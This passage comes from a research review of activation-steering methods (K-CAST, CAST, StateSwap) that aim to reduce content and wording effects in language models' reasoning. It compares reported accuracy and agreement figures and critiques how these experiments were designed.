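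For Llama 3.2 3B, K-CAST raised accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut the content effect from 17.5 points to 4.0. CAST raised accuracy only to 81.0% and cut the content effect only to 15.7 points, so keeping the individual examples helped a lot. For Qwen2.5 3B, neither method changed accuracy by more than a point, but both reduced the content effect, from 7.1 points to 4.4 with CAST and 5.2 with K-CAST.

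These methods first predict the correct answer with a vote and then push the model towards it. A vote accurate enough to guide the steering might also be accurate enough to answer the question directly, so it is important to compare the steered model's accuracy with the vote's.

Valentino and colleagues could label every training example and every mistake because a syllogism's validity depends only on its form. Risky choice has no equivalent of validity. In a choice between a sure $2,100 and a gamble worth $2,100 on average, neither option is a mistake, so researchers have no correct and incorrect answers from which to build the vector, and no correct answer to predict when choosing its sign.

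They could predict the frame instead, as signed subtraction does, but they would still have to decide which choice both frames should lead to. Using expected value to define the correct choice would settle that, but it would also remove any risk aversion, contrary to the fourth premise.

Even though syllogisms have clear correct answers, fixed vectors derived from them transferred unevenly to a different test of deduction. They raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 62.2% to 52.2%.

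### Swapping states between wordings

Another approach uses no general direction. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team that ran the NormBank tests) gave Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice questions with two kinds of instruction. The support wording asked for the correct options, and the elimination wording asked for the wrong ones. Both wordings have the same answer key, since identifying the wrong options also identifies the correct ones.

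The researchers ended every prompt with a token that the models had never seen in training. They ran each question under both wordings and saved the activations at that token. They then ran it again, replacing the token's activations with those from the other wording. They did this at layers 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM, where activations for the two wordings were easiest to tell apart.

The table shows results before and after the swap on selected subjects from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and on Chinese medical questions from MedQA. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and overlap figures.

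| Model and test | Correct, support wording | Correct, elimination wording | Correct under only one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 18.3% → 17.6% |
| Qwen, MedQA | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 18.6% → 16.0% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 21.1% → 17.3% |
| GLM, MedQA | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 17.8% → 14.9% |

Gao and colleagues measure agreement by dividing the number of questions answered correctly under both wordings by the number answered correctly under at least one. This ratio rises with accuracy even if successes under the two wordings are independent, from 60% when each wording has 75% accuracy to 64% when each has 78%. The last column is less affected by this and still shows a modest improvement, but it doesn't measure whether the model gave the same wrong answer under both wordings.

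The swap would not have improved agreement if the swapped activations fully determined the answer. The support prompt would have given the elimination prompt's old answer and vice versa, leaving just as many disagreements. With gain and loss prompts, a complete two-way swap would reverse the frame gap instead of closing it. In these experiments, accuracy rose under both wordings, so the result probably came from combining the new activations with the original text.

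Several controls suggest that the contents of the swapped activations matter. Gao and colleagues scored how similar each response was to the original, with 1 meaning almost no change. The median was 0.88 after a swap between wordings, but 0.66 after replacing the activations with zeros and 0.62 after replacing them with random samples from other prompts. Swapping the last ordinary token of the prompt instead had little effect (median 0.98). When the researchers put the new token before the answer options or before the whole question, more than 95% of responses were incoherent or unusable.

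These controls don't isolate the wording. Swapping activations between two paraphrases of the support instruction for the same question would show whether the improvement requires a contrast between support and elimination, or just a second reading of the question. Simple voting is also a useful comparison, because combining Qwen's ordinary answers under both wordings gave 80.2% accuracy on the medical questions, almost the same as the support wording with swapped activations.

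### What averaging would lose

A swap can show that an activation affects the answer, but it leaves open whether one average vector could have the same effect. For gain and loss prompts, copying the gain activation into the loss prompt and subtracting the frame direction would change problem *i* as follows:

- Swap: h(loss promptᵢ) + [h(gain promptᵢ) − h(loss promptᵢ)]
- Subtraction: h(loss promptᵢ) − d

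The term in square brackets differs for every problem, whereas d is the same for all of them. If the individual differences point in many directions, the swap could close the gap even though subtraction does very little. A swap just before the answer might also work by carrying over the model's upcoming choice.

Researchers could directly measure how much of the effect averaging removes. They would copy the gain activation into the loss prompt, but not the reverse, and see how much of the log-odds gap disappears. They would then subtract the averaged direction d at the same token and layers. If copying closes 80% of the gap and subtraction closes 20%, most of the effect at that location depends on details that averaging removes.

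The swap would still be an impractical remedy, because it needs both versions of the prompt every time the model runs. A system with both versions could average the two sets of probabilities without changing the activations.

Gao and colleagues also tested an average direction, this time without the extra token. For 50 questions, they appended the correct letter to both the support and elimination prompts, subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's and averaged the differences. They then added or subtracted this wording direction one layer at a time while the models answered the medical questions. The wording direction usually reduced accuracy less than a standard vector contrasting correct with incorrect letters. At the weaker negative strength, Qwen's accuracy averaged 81.6% across layers with the wording direction and 76.0% with the standard vector. The researchers note that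 higher accuracy may only mean that the model was more robust to the intervention.

Adding the wording direction at the stronger positive strength lowered Qwen's accuracy to about 23% at layers 15 to 17, slightly worse than guessing among four options. All three layers are in the range where the two wordings were easiest to distinguish and where swaps had raised accuracy, so adding an average difference can be harmful at layers where swapping individual activations is not. The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the average direction made the answers under the two wordings more similar.
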